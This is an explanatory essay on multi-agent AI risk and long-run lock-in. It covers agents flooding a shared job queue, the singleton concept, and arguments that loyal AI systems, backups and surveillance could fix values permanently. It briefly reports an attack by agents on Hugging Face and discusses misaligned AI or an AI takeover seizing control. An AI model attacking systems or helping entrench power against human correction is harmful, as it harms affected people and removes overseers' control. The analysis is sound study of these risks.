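# Long-run outcomes of a world with many AI systems: lock-in and the case for system-level safety

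## What the debate is about

Most technical work on AI safety concerns one AI system at a time. It usually aims for individual alignment, which means that a system reliably does what its developer or user intends. Since about 2020, a growing number of researchers have argued that achieving this would still leave a serious problem. Companies, governments and private individuals are deploying very many AI systems that affect one another, and their combined effect could be a lasting outcome that nobody chose. The debate is about whether this argument is right, and whether safety researchers should therefore shift some of their effort from single systems to the combined behavior of many.

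A hypothetical case illustrates the worry. Ten firms rent time on the same computing service, which can run only so many jobs. Each firm has an AI agent, a system that acts over many steps with little supervision, and instructs it to get the firm's jobs run. The service allocates free slots roughly in proportion to the requests it receives, so if every agent sends one request a second, each firm gets a tenth of the slots. If one agent starts sending thirty, it accounts for 30 of the 39 requests each second, and its firm gets 77% of the slots. That agent is following its instruction, and the other nine soon do the same for the same reason, bringing the total to 300 requests a second. Each firm again gets a tenth of the slots, but far fewer jobs run because the service now spends most of its capacity turning requests away. No single agent can fix this by holding back. If one returned to one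 request a second, it would be sending 1 in 271, and its firm would get almost nothing.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reports a similar case in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). In one experiment, agents managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, they soon set up programs that polled the system thirty times a second. One run produced 2.4 million job requests and 117 accepted jobs. The experiment does not establish that every agent was perfectly obedient, but the queue could collapse without any agent disobeying anyone.

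### The basic terms

An AI system's principal is the person, firm or state on whose behalf it acts. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, formally distinguish problems of control, where an agent fails its principal, from problems of cooperation, where a group of agents fails to work well together. In the ten-firm case, every agent serves its principal, so there is no problem of control, but there is a very bad problem of cooperation. The ten firms lack system-level safety, which a whole population of AI systems, people and institutions has when its joint behaviour does not cause serious harm.

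Whether aligned systems can do harm together depends partly on what "aligned" means. If a system counts as aligned only when its effects on society turn out well, then the ten agents were never aligned, and by definition aligned systems cannot do harm together. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, warns against this usage because it lets people relabel almost any bad outcome as misalignment after the fact. Suppose an AI system had invented the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2000. That would have looked fine given the intentions and knowledge of the time. If Transformers later did great damage, the inventor would count as misaligned when judged purely in hindsight. Großmann wants the target fixed in advance, and the definition of individual alignment used above does this. However, this definition also makes the thesis easier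 to defend, since few people ever supposed that obedience to ten competing owners would produce harmony. An agent with some concern for the other nine firms might have proposed a quota.

The owner of the computing service could also have helped by acting as a referee, allowing each firm one request a second and cutting off any that sent more. A world with a referee over everyone is called a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, able to ward off threats to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain. That agency could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful machine, or even a moral code that spread everywhere and enforced itself. Because the term only describes who can overrule whom, a singleton could contain millions of AI systems with clashing aims, as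 a liberal state contains citizens with clashing aims. In a multipolar world, like today's, several actors hold lasting power and none can overrule the rest.

Lock-in, finally, is what happens when some large feature of the world that used to be open becomes fixed for a very long time.

### Four claims in one

The thesis usually arrives as a package. It contains four claims, which call for different evidence:

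1. Composition: the safety of the parts does not guarantee the safety of the whole.
2. Accumulation: the resulting harms build up, and people do not correct them in time.
3. Permanence: the outcome can become permanent.
4. Priority: safety effort should therefore move towards the system level.

The composition claim is modest if read literally, because a single counterexample disproves a guarantee. The plainest reason for it, given by Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, is that agents aligned with different actors can still end up in conflict if those actors' interests diverge. They use "conflict" broadly, for any outcome among parties with partly different aims that could be better for some without being worse for the others, so the flooded queue counts. The stronger claim that groups of well-behaved systems will often go wrong in ways that matter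 has less support. Großmann argues that alignment "does not generally compose", but concedes that none of the studies cited for the point established that its agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted.

Composition can fail without harm accumulating. In the ten-firm case, ten annoyed engineers have called the computing service by lunchtime, and by evening it has a limit on requests. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) describes a hypothetical case that gets worse with time. A hundred fishing boats hear a radio warning of whales. Ninety turn back, but ten carry on and come home with a catch, and the next time fewer captains are likely to turn back. According to the essay, people have norms, reputations and laws to slow this decline, but AI agents so far have no equivalent of their own.

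The central disagreement is over how far existing institutions would keep a world with many AI systems safe. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, present both an optimistic and a pessimistic view. Optimists can point to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which countries signed 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. Pessimists can point to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing automated trading systems made the American stock market plunge, and to the First World War, when military tactics lagged far behind machine guns and gas. But the flash crash is better evidence for composition than for accumulation, because prices recovered most of the fall the same day.

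Permanence requires more than accumulation. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, uses the rise of farming as an example of a huge change that nobody chose. Farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win when they fought hunter-gatherers over territory. Over thousands of years the hunter-gatherers moved away, died out or took up farming themselves, even though early farmers were worse fed and more diseased than the people they displaced. Even accumulation on this scale was not permanent, because the industrial revolution later remade the farming societies. Assadi thinks a future change of this kind might be permanent, either because technology stops producing revolutions that upset the winners, or because competition changes what the actors value and so what anyone would later choose.

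The permanence claim can also be true for reasons unrelated to composition. Bostrom suggested that a singleton with good enough surveillance and security technology might last forever. In principle, one ruler with one obedient AI system could achieve this without any interaction among many systems.

The priority claim is a judgement about where the next researcher or the next million dollars would do the most good. Someone may accept all the earlier claims and still reject this one, because they think nobody knows how to restrain worldwide competition or that trying would be dangerous. Assadi leaves room for both worries. Someone might also think the single-system problem comes first. Hammond and colleagues themselves describe that problem as far from solved and the many-agent version as strictly more complex. The optimistic view in Critch and Krueger accepts composition but doubts priority.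 On this view, many people using many powerful systems does create a new problem, but ordinary institutions will deal with it, so researchers need not prepare technical solutions ahead of time. Critch and Krueger do not say whether the optimist is right, only that it is wise to think the problem through before the world needs the answer.

People can also want more work on the safety of the whole system without believing that any outcome would be permanent. Großmann's case for investing now in more resilient institutions is based on harms that spread and grow, whether or not they last forever.

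Some made-up numbers show how far apart these positions can be. Suppose a reader gives the ambitious version of composition a 90% chance, accumulation a 50% chance if composition fails to protect us, and permanence a 20% chance if harms do accumulate. The full story then has a 9% chance of being right. This reader thinks the story is probably wrong, but might still think a 9% chance of a permanent bad outcome justifies spending a good deal of money.

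### Where the idea came from

Bostrom's note on the singleton, which grew out of informal remarks published in 2002, already weighed the risks of unregulated competition against those of a single power that nobody can remove. It lists problems that a world of many independent powers may be unable to solve, including arms races, a race to colonise space that uses up the resources everyone wanted, and evolution towards ways of life that nobody would choose. A singleton could solve them, and Bostrom thought it more likely than not that one would eventually form. But when one state among many goes bad, rivals can overtake it, its people can leave, and happier societies nearby can serve as a model for reform. None of these remedies would work under a bad singleton.

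In the 2010s the multipolar alternative got more attention. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave it fairly little space. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, says this probably did not reflect any wider agreement, and names the economist Robin Hanson as perhaps the loudest proponent of the view that many powers are likelier than one. The chapter's forecast is mostly economic. If cheap machine substitutes for human workers arrive quickly, under light regulation and strong property rights, wages fall to about the price of the substitute and the owners of capital collect the income. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, lists several other strands, including work on AI companies racing to the bottom on safety standards and the blogger Scott Alexander's "ascended economy", a network of companies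 that runs without people and gradually stops serving them.

Around 2020 the subject became a research programme. Critch and Krueger classified delegation by whether one or many people delegate to one or many AI systems. They found that most safety research dealt with one person and one system, and argued that this arrangement would not last. Outsiders would want a share in any powerful system, its makers might disagree over its use, the makers would have reason to sell copies, and rivals would build their own. Later that year, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) distinguished "vertical" coordination, between a machine and a clear principal, from "horizontal" coordination among several principals, and set up a field to study the horizontal kind. In a 2021 essay, Critch added the idea of an agent-agnostic process, which continues whichever agents fill its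 roles. As a harmless example, if one member of a group walking to a restaurant is distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Critch's worrying example is competition to produce, and the essay's "Production Web" story describes automated companies that squeeze people out. Critch regards work on agents and work on the processes around them as complementary, and arguably both necessary. In 2025 Hammond and 43 co-authors published a full taxonomy of the ways groups of agents fail, and *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of published AI risks, now has a separate category for multi-agent risk.

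### Why the question is practical in 2026

In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues described groups of advanced agents as relatively rare, though some were already trading large financial assets. That has changed. *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026) cites a run in which OpenAI set about 10,000 agents to work on one mathematical problem. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) describes swarms at the coding-tool company Cursor that build a web browser or a database program from scratch, and what goes wrong when they save 1,000 code changes a second, too many for anyone to read. Davenport reckons, as a rule of thumb, that people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents, and would outlaw large swarms.

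Rare errors matter when there are many agents. If each agent has a one in 10,000 chance of making a serious mistake, and the mistakes are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 10,000 agents will make one. Anthropic has repeatedly found that copies of the same model tend to act alike, so assuming independence is optimistic, and many copies may make the same mistake together.

Safety testing has not kept up with the risks from interacting agents. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) treats collusion and cascading failures as dangers that tests of one agent cannot predict. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, finds almost no tests of several agents together in the safety documents that developers publish with new models. Anderson also judges that the involvement of multiple agents was important in three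 of the past year's most prominent safety incidents, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

A swarm of ten thousand agents working on one problem for one company is more like a workforce than like ten rival firms. It can provide evidence that individually safe agents may be unsafe together, but little evidence about a multipolar world, where no common employer can stop all the agents.

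### What kinds of evidence there are

Formal models are most useful for studying composition. A valid proof can establish that safe parts don't guarantee a safe whole, but not how often real systems meet its assumptions. Experiments on groups of agents help with that question, and can track harms as they build up over a limited time. Anthropic's game-building runs, for instance, lasted twelve hours, which is too short to support conclusions about centuries. Observing systems in use provides the most direct evidence on how harms accumulate, because it is the only one of these methods in which real owners, engineers and regulators can step in, but the record is still short.

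Claims about permanence need different evidence, from history and theory. History shows how long values and institutions have lasted and what ended them, but only in societies of people who aged, died and disagreed with their parents. Theoretical work considers whether advanced AI would remove those sources of change. Scenarios combine composition, accumulation and permanence into one course of events. This exposes steps that a general argument can skip, but a coherent scenario may still be improbable. The priority claim depends on all of this evidence, and also on whether the proposed remedies work and what they would take away from the unfinished task of aligning single systems.

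## Theory: how advanced AI could fix values or institutions in place

No empire or creed has ever fixed the world in place permanently, so anyone who thinks AI could make an outcome permanent needs to explain how. The most detailed attempt is *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022), a long essay that the research organisation Forethought republished in 2023. It examines what would be technically feasible once there is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Most of the argument is about one dominant power with a great many obedient AI systems, so it is relevant to the permanence claim but hardly to composition.

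### What counts as lock-in

Finnveden and colleagues consider an important feature of the long-run future locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty about it before and far less afterwards, because only a much smaller set of outcomes still has any real probability. Human extinction would be one example. Another would be independent groups of settlers scattering so far through space that nobody could ever coordinate them again. Finnveden and colleagues worry most about global value lock-in, which they think of as lasting at least millions of years. Powerful actors might end up with any of many different values before it happens, but afterwards they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to leave that set.

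Finnveden and colleagues measure the uncertainty in this definition from the viewpoint of an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours and knows everything except what is effectively random, such as the weather or the DNA of people not yet born. Lock-in happens when this observer becomes less uncertain about the future. If the definition used an ordinary person's uncertainty instead, that person could cause lock-in just by reading a good forecast.

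The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier used the term, in *The Precipice* (2020), for a point at which key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". Suppose a ruler could easily repeal a law but never will. The law is not locked in on Ord's definition, because someone can easily change it, but it is locked in on the newer one, because it is nearly certain to survive. Finnveden and colleagues avoid Ord's wording because it depends on who has which options, which is often unclear. For example, if engineers build an AI system to dislike a certain change, it is hard to say whether the system is unable to make the change or just unwilling. They admit that their own definition doesn't distinguish someone's rash decision to freeze their current opinions from the settled views of a society that has thought for centuries and would still listen to a new argument.

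The philosopher William MacAskill made value lock-in a main theme of the book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill calls the Finnveden definition the best available but finds the term "lock-in" awkward. It suggests a state that nobody can escape, but in some of the most worrying cases people could change things and don't. It also suggests that something stays the same. But if either the United States or China came to dominate the world after building superintelligent AI, which country won could matter for ever, even if the winner's system of government later changed dramatically. So MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". An effect counts if it could easily have failed to happen, lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably changes how good we should expect the future to be.

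### Storing values without errors

The argument that lock-in is feasible starts with memory. Writing has let people influence the world for thousands of years after their deaths, but nobody can find out what the Bible's writers would have thought about a dilemma created by a new technology, because they didn't write down enough. If engineers learn to emulate human brains in software, an institution could store emulations of its founders and consult them about such dilemmas. Otherwise, it could train an AGI to understand a goal such as "preserve democracy" by letting it question the founders about edge cases for as long as necessary. Finnveden and colleagues think the same method would work for a ban on certain weapons, reverence for a particular religion, or whatever some chosen group of people would have wanted.

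Files can decay, but keeping extra copies makes permanent loss much less likely. Suppose a stored mind has a one-in-a-million chance of corruption each year. Over a million years, its chance of being corrupted is about 63% (1 − 0.999999^1,000,000). Now suppose the institution keeps three copies, compares them once a year, and replaces any copy that differs from the other two with the version they share. The archive is lost only if at least two copies are corrupted in the same year. The chance of that is about three in a trillion per year (three possible pairs, each with a chance of one in a million squared), or about three in a million over the whole period, which is roughly 200,000 times lower than with a single copy.

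Finnveden did a more realistic calculation when a reader, Trammell, asked what it would take to preserve a petabyte (a million gigabytes) for a billion years. A single bit has a 0.4% chance of lasting that long at a typical failure rate for computer memory. With three copies of every bit and a daily majority vote, any given bit is almost certain to survive, but a petabyte has so many bits that about a million would still be wrong at the end. Five copies give a 99.99% chance that every bit is right. Storing all five copies at each of five sites, in case of earthquakes or careless staff, takes 25 times the original storage. Trammell then asked whether a civilisation that used 96% of its storage for backups would lose out to less careful rivals. Finnveden replied that protecting every bit this way would probably be a serious handicap, but protecting a few crucial files, such as the minds of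 some decision-makers, would take few resources.

These numbers hold only if the errors are independent. Suppose the three copies in the example also face a one-in-ten-million chance each year of an accident that ruins them all at once. The risk over a million years is then about 10%, roughly 30,000 times higher than before, and adding more copies in the same building would not reduce it. Finnveden and colleagues consider independence a fair assumption for small hardware faults but not for a meteor hitting the computer, so they would spread the copies around the world.

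The remaining threat is global disasters. The paper cites Ord's estimate that natural events have about a 1 in 10,000 chance this century of wiping out humanity or causing a collapse with no recovery. If that rate held for a million years, the chance of such a catastrophe would again be about 63%, so an institution meant to last that long would have to survive disasters much better than humans can. The paper argues that it would. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten the whole world mainly by throwing up dust that blocks the sun for a few years, and machines with nuclear power or enough stored energy could last until the sky cleared.

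### Keeping AI staff loyal

Error correction ensures that a computer keeps its data and runs its programs correctly, but a program can run correctly, learn something new and end up with different goals. An institution that wants competent staff can't prevent this by forbidding all learning. If an AGI kept its goals in a separate file, backing up that file would be enough to preserve them. But humans are the only general intelligence we know, and our values seem mixed up with our habits, intuitions and ways of thinking. Finnveden and colleagues think the same may be true of AGI.

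The institution also needs AI systems that are loyal to begin with, which means solving individual alignment. The paper argues that lock-in requires only a fairly easy version of this. Human-level systems would be enough, and an institution without rivals could use slow and expensive methods of checking them. Its founders might also accept an AI that mostly shared their values, since the alternative is to hand over to generation after generation of heirs. Progress on individual alignment therefore makes this kind of lock-in easier, which is awkward for safety research. Failing at alignment doesn't avoid the problem either, because the paper predicts that misaligned AI systems would then end up in charge, with no return to business as usual.

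To keep loyal systems from drifting, the institution would rely heavily on old copies. It could store the original AGI and restart it to answer hard questions. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, instead of the Supreme Court, what the US Constitution means. For an important decision, the institution could start many copies of the original, explain the situation to each in a different order, and go with the majority. It could frequently reset systems with routine jobs to a tested state. Research systems need long experience, so they couldn't be reset as often. Instead, supervisors that spent much less time on the subject would have to approve each new design. Testers could also simulate crises and inspect the systems' internal computations for signs of disloyalty.

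The voting has the same weakness as the backups. Suppose the institution enforces a weapons ban, and 101 copies of the original AGI must decide whether a new device breaks it. If each copy had an independent 10% chance of getting this wrong, the majority would almost never be wrong. But if one misleading argument fools every copy, the vote can't correct the mistake. Anthropic found that copies of the same model tend to act alike, which suggests this is a realistic danger.

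Wei Dai, another reader of the essay, gave a more elaborate example. A civilisation has locked in the goal of producing as much pleasure as possible. One of its AIs finds an apparently convincing argument for a design that yields twice the pleasure from the same resources, but the argument exploits a reasoning flaw that all the civilisation's AIs share, and the new design produces something else. Finnveden broadly agreed that this could happen, though a civilisation could make it less likely by redoing its reasoning under many different conditions. A very cautious civilisation could also give most of its AIs narrow jobs and forbid them all from doing anything that resembled philosophy, though Finnveden called this a bad idea. Wei Dai doubted that such a ban could be precise, because deciding how to use a new technology safely often involves philosophical questions. Wei Dai also objected that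 showing lock-in is feasible doesn't show how much value would be lost in achieving it. If the only way to achieve lock-in wastes 99% of what the future could have been worth, that is more important to know than that lock-in is possible. This objection is fair, because the case for perfect loyalty is most convincing for an institution that is willing to stop learning, and few people would want to create one.

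### Holding power against everyone else

The last step assumes a dominant institution with no serious military or economic rival and as many loyal AI systems as it wants. Many coups and revolutions succeeded because soldiers or police joined them or stood aside. A government with loyal AI soldiers would not have this weakness, and it could also afford to watch everyone. In 2022, hardware with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent, and the price of computing had been falling at least sixfold per decade. At that rate, the cost would fall to about five cents an hour in thirty years. Finnveden and colleagues suspect that much less surveillance would be enough, as long as it stopped others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. Citizens might even keep the vote. The main doubt Finnveden and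 colleagues raise is about cybersecurity, since a hack might do more damage when power is so centralised.

It is less clear how such an institution would come to exist. The essay describes only what would be possible if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set one up. The philosopher Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, objects that this makes the danger depend on something close to world peace, which is a lot to expect from great powers under the stress of climate change. Schliesser also thinks MacAskill treats technology as the cause of lock-in and neglects the institutions that keep a variety of values alive. Schliesser argues that writing greatly increased the variety of ideas, and that nothing about technology in general makes people's values more alike.

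Lock-in could also happen without agreement. MacAskill thinks that if AI speeds up its own development, a small lead could soon become a decisive advantage for one country or alliance. Robin Hanson is sceptical. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he says the only scenario offered that seems remotely able to produce a takeover is "foom", in which a single AI quickly becomes more capable than the rest of humanity combined.

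Holden Karnofsky regards lock-in as one of the two weakest points in his series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century in history. *Weak point in "most important century"* (Karnofsky, 2021) lists sources of change that technology could greatly reduce or remove: death, generational turnover, governments' limited control over what goes on, natural events, and leaders' desire to improve things. Competition between societies is harder to remove, because a government with complete control at home can still be attacked from abroad. Competition might end if one power pulled far ahead, if the great powers divided up space between them, or if defence became much easier than attack. Finnveden conceded in a reply to readers of *AGI and Lock-In* that rivalry among several powers could prevent lock-in in practice. Finnveden took the possibility of a dominant institution seriously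 largely because it sounded plausible and there were no great arguments for confidence in any particular alternative, which is reason to keep the possibility open but weak support for a forecast.

### From ten secure years to a million

MacAskill describes other ways in which people could gain lasting control, some of which don't require a dictator. The simplest is immortality. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, copies of him could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army, and might still be there. But death may matter less than this suggests. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that, without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer.

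Rulers who did die could design their successors. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose preferences are chosen by their makers. A dictator could therefore create a population that sincerely approved of the regime and would never need watching. Free societies could also fix their values in place by accident. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older generations die and are replaced by ones with better views. If moral progress works the same way, parents and companies could stop it by giving every new being the moral opinions of the day.

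People might also alter themselves to make their beliefs immune to future evidence. A religious believer could do this to protect their faith, and social pressure might lead ordinary people to do it with the opinions their community most valued. Finally, a society might reach technological maturity, the point at which it has discovered essentially everything there is to discover. After that, no new invention could threaten the power of the people in charge.

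A regime wouldn't need all of this from the start. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders are secure for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and then use those twenty to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the periods keep doubling, the seventeenth ends after about 1.3 million years. To last that long, the leaders also have to become more secure with each period. If each period had a 90% chance of success, the regime would have only a 17% chance of getting through all seventeen. If the chance of failure instead halved each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the regime would have about an 81% chance of lasting indefinitely. The leaders would still have to survive the early decades, when their methods are new.

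Lock-in could start without any grand plan. Finnveden and colleagues point out that AI could speed up technological change and shifts of power so much that a human ruler would see great turmoil in a single year. Leaders who only wanted to live out their lives safely might then invest heavily in stability. Many of these investments, such as building a system to enforce international agreements, would be largely one-off, so extending security from a century to ten thousand years might take little extra effort.

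### Would the effects wash out?

Critics of attempts to improve the distant future often say that the effects of anything we do now will "wash out" over time, though many make an exception for extinction, which clearly lasts. MacAskill replies first that past upheaval doesn't guarantee future upheaval. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, then settles in a slot. Whether history could settle in a similar way depends on whether the mechanisms above would work.

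MacAskill's second reply is that extinction is less of an exception than it seems. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Even if none did, there is perhaps an even chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. With even odds for each, human extinction would leave the region empty only a quarter of the time. Preventing extinction would then mostly affect who lives here, so anyone who wants to prevent it for the sake of the distant future needs a view on whether the replacements would be worse than us. The same is true of an AI takeover, which would probably leave behind a growing civilisation of AI systems.

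This is a good answer to people who want to prevent an AI takeover for the sake of the distant future but think other long-run effects are hopeless to predict. It is a weaker answer to someone who doubts all such predictions, because that person could accept that the choice between American and Chinese dominance would matter forever and still have no idea which would be better in a million years.

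Hanson disputes the mechanisms themselves, arguing that immortality doesn't produce stable values because firms, cities and nations can live indefinitely and their values often change greatly. Software can also last for ever, but it consistently rots. *Will World Government Rot?* explains that programmers keep adapting large programs to new features, hardware and customers until the parts depend on each other so much that any further change is difficult. Eventually they discard the program and start again. Legal systems get more tangled in a similar way, older firms grow more slowly, and empires rise and fall. Hanson suggests that a world government might rot too.

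Keeping more copies would not prevent this. Software rots even when every bit of it is stored perfectly, because the world around it changes. The best reply available to Finnveden and colleagues is that a dominant institution could stop the world from changing, though the result would be stagnation. Rot also might not remove a bad world government. Companies that rot go under because their customers can go elsewhere, so a government with no rivals might go on governing badly for a very long time.

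### If reflection leads everyone to the same place

Finnveden and colleagues accept that anyone who thinks for long enough might reach the same moral conclusions, so that it would matter little who ends up in control. In that case, their claim that many different values could be locked in would apply only to institutions that refused to keep thinking seriously about philosophy. The important question would then be whether those in power allowed reflection at all.

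In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse doubt that people would converge on the same values. They report, however, that a surprising number of early readers thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what was truly valuable and bringing most of it about. People today widely agree that health, wealth and freedom are valuable, but these are useful for almost any goal. As technology provides plenty of all three, people will have to decide what they ultimately want them for, and may then disagree much more. Some of today's agreement also results from pressure. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, but their church gave it up in 1890 after years of pressure from the US government, when its president said he had received a revelation.

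Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that people have hardly begun to reflect, so their views may end up much further apart than they are now. They compare this to two walkers who leave the same spot in different directions and are still close together after ten metres, but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. People will drift apart like this if moral reflection is partly a random walk, but if good arguments steadily pull them towards the truth, they will come together however far they have to go. The comparison doesn't show which of these describes moral reflection. Superintelligent advisers would help with factual mistakes and bad logic, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think that people with different starting points and different ideas of how to reflect could avoid such mistakes and still disagree, or could ignore the advice.

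### Feasible, likely and desirable

Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about the steps on storing information and suppressing threats, and less confident about the loyalty of AI staff. They are especially confident that a society could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so by stagnating completely. Setting aside encounters with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and they say the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%. These probabilities concern whether someone could build such a society and don't include the chance that anyone would.

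MacAskill goes further and estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal chances. A century with a one-in-three chance of settling which, and no other effect, would reduce the expected variance by a third. MacAskill attributes most of the reduction to events other than extinction or an AI takeover, so the estimate includes judgements about how people will behave, which are much harder to check than the arithmetic of backups.

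One argument that lock-in is likely is that it has to happen only once. Karnofsky notes that a society opposed to lock-in keeps getting chances to change its mind, whereas a society in favour might need only a few years to make the decision permanent. If the chance of lock-in were 1% per century, the cumulative chance would pass 50% after about 7,000 years. But the argument assumes that the chance per century doesn't shrink, and it gives little reason to expect lock-in soon. Perhaps almost nobody would want to build an institution that they could never change. Finnveden and colleagues think getting the various powers to agree is a much bigger obstacle than the expense.

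Some kinds of stability would be good. People might want basic human rights to last forever, or a permanent ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a good institution might resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting and moral reflection. A dictator trying to keep power would need some of the same techniques. MacAskill's book describes a related "lock-in paradox", in which preventing a bad and thorough lock-in may require locking in some institutions first. The book's ideal is a "long reflection", perhaps lasting centuries, in which people in a secure world work out what they value before doing anything irreversible. Hanson considers this dangerous, because a central power strong enough to protect the reflection and limit competition between nations would also be strong enough to take over and keep control permanently.

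## Theory: lock-in without a single ruler

A multipolar world could become locked in, although the feasibility argument for lock-in depends on there being one dominant institution, which rival powers may never allow to form. Weapons might favour defenders so strongly that borders never move again. Rival powers might jointly build AI systems to enforce a treaty for ever. Settlers might spread so far through space that nobody could coordinate them. Each of these would fix the world by ending some kind of competition. Continued competition might also fix it, by rewarding the same traits whoever was in charge until every powerful actor had them.

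### Borders that never move

International relations theorists call a situation defence-dominant when holding territory is much easier and cheaper than taking it, so that weak states can survive beside strong ones. This has never lasted. Castles and trenches favoured defenders until attackers found ways to overcome them. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill suggests that defence-dominance could last indefinitely if it still held at technological maturity, because nobody could then invent a new weapon to upset it. That would end conquest, which has often replaced one political system with another.

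Each power could then keep forever whatever it held at that point. MacAskill's main example is the first allocation of star systems. If they go to whoever arrives first, the most powerful groups in the early years of settlement could keep nearly everything. The richest bidders could do the same if governments auction the systems. An international body might choose a more principled rule and still get it wrong. Owners could later trade star systems or give them away, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first.

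MacAskill thinks this could come surprisingly soon after AI starts to speed up technological progress. Sending small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, would probably take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output, though one hour of that output equals roughly two billion years of humanity's present energy use. The argument also depends on whether a star system is easy to defend, which nobody knows.

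Even if a country's borders were secure, its citizens could still change its values. But MacAskill points out that a country could use AI to enforce its constitution permanently without dominating anyone else. If it also kept a stable share of world power, part of the future would be locked in.

### Treaties that enforce themselves

States often can't trust each other's promises, because the balance of power may change later. Suppose two states dispute resources worth 100. A war would destroy 20 and give the remaining 80 to the winner. If the stronger state has a 60% chance of winning, war is worth 48 to it and 32 to the weaker one, so both would prefer to split the resources 60–40. But if the stronger state's chance will soon rise to 90%, war will be worth 72 to it, and it will demand at least that much. The weaker state can then expect no more than 28, so it does better to fight now.

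Finnveden and colleagues, in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-In*, suggest that AI could solve this problem. The two states could jointly design AI systems to uphold the 60–40 split and give them enough military power to enforce it. MacAskill adds that each side would need to verify that every military and police AI in both countries was loyal to the treaty. This would require far better methods of working out an AI's goals from its internal workings. Each side would also have to be sure that the other had no hidden systems, which inspecting the declared ones wouldn't establish.

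A treaty like this would preserve the balance of power from the day the states signed it, which is why the weaker state would want it and also why it could lock in a bad arrangement. The states could include an expiry date or a way to amend the terms, and MacAskill doesn't claim that every worthwhile treaty would be permanent. A treaty that covered every power and every important question would amount to a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense. The world would stay multipolar only under a narrower treaty, such as a ban on attacking one another.

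### Settlers too far apart to agree

Distance could make agreement impossible even among people who wanted it. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so a question sent from one edge to the other would take about 200,000 years to get an answer. A decision to leave would also be hard to reverse. If a ship departs at 99.9% of the speed of light and its government sends a recall signal a year later, the signal will take 999 years to catch up. Finnveden and colleagues count this kind of scattering as lock-in. Once it had happened, nobody could impose a common ban on, for example, a dangerous weapon.

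This would lock in the lack of a common government, but not necessarily a variety of values. If every ship carried the same goals, protected against copying errors, the colonies could keep them without ever communicating. They could also carry agreed procedures for settling differences if they met again. If the ships left with different goals, that variety could last just as long. Finnveden and colleagues also mention Robin Hanson's alternative picture, in which colonists vary a great deal and selection favours some over others.

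### How selection could favour one set of values

A reader of *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, Forethought's summary of MacAskill's argument, similarly suggested that several undying institutions with conflicting values might keep fighting, and natural selection would continue. The reader concluded that the future would be no more settled than the evolution of life on Earth. But selection can also make an outcome predictable if it keeps favouring the same traits.

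In a simple example, an economy has two types of AI-run firm. One spends part of its income on looking after people and grows 8% a year. The other reinvests everything and grows 10% a year, but starts with only 1% of the economy. The ratio of the faster type's size to the slower type's rises by about 1.85% a year (1.10/1.08). For the faster type to go from 1% to 99% of the economy, this ratio must rise from 1:99 to 99:1, or 9,801-fold, which takes about 500 years (ln 9,801 ÷ ln 1.0185). The faster type has only 6% of the economy after a century, and reaches half after 250 years. If the growth rates were 100% and 80%, the whole change would take about 87 years. In both cases, no firm attacks another, and the slower firms keep growing throughout.

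The argument needs variation, inheritance, and growth that depends on values. Firms must differ in how much they care about people, later versions of a firm must resemble earlier ones, and caring must affect how fast a firm grows. The Price equation, a standard formula for how selection changes a trait, shows how these fit together. With perfect inheritance and two types, the yearly change in the faster type's share is

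p(1 − p)(g₁ − g₂) / ḡ

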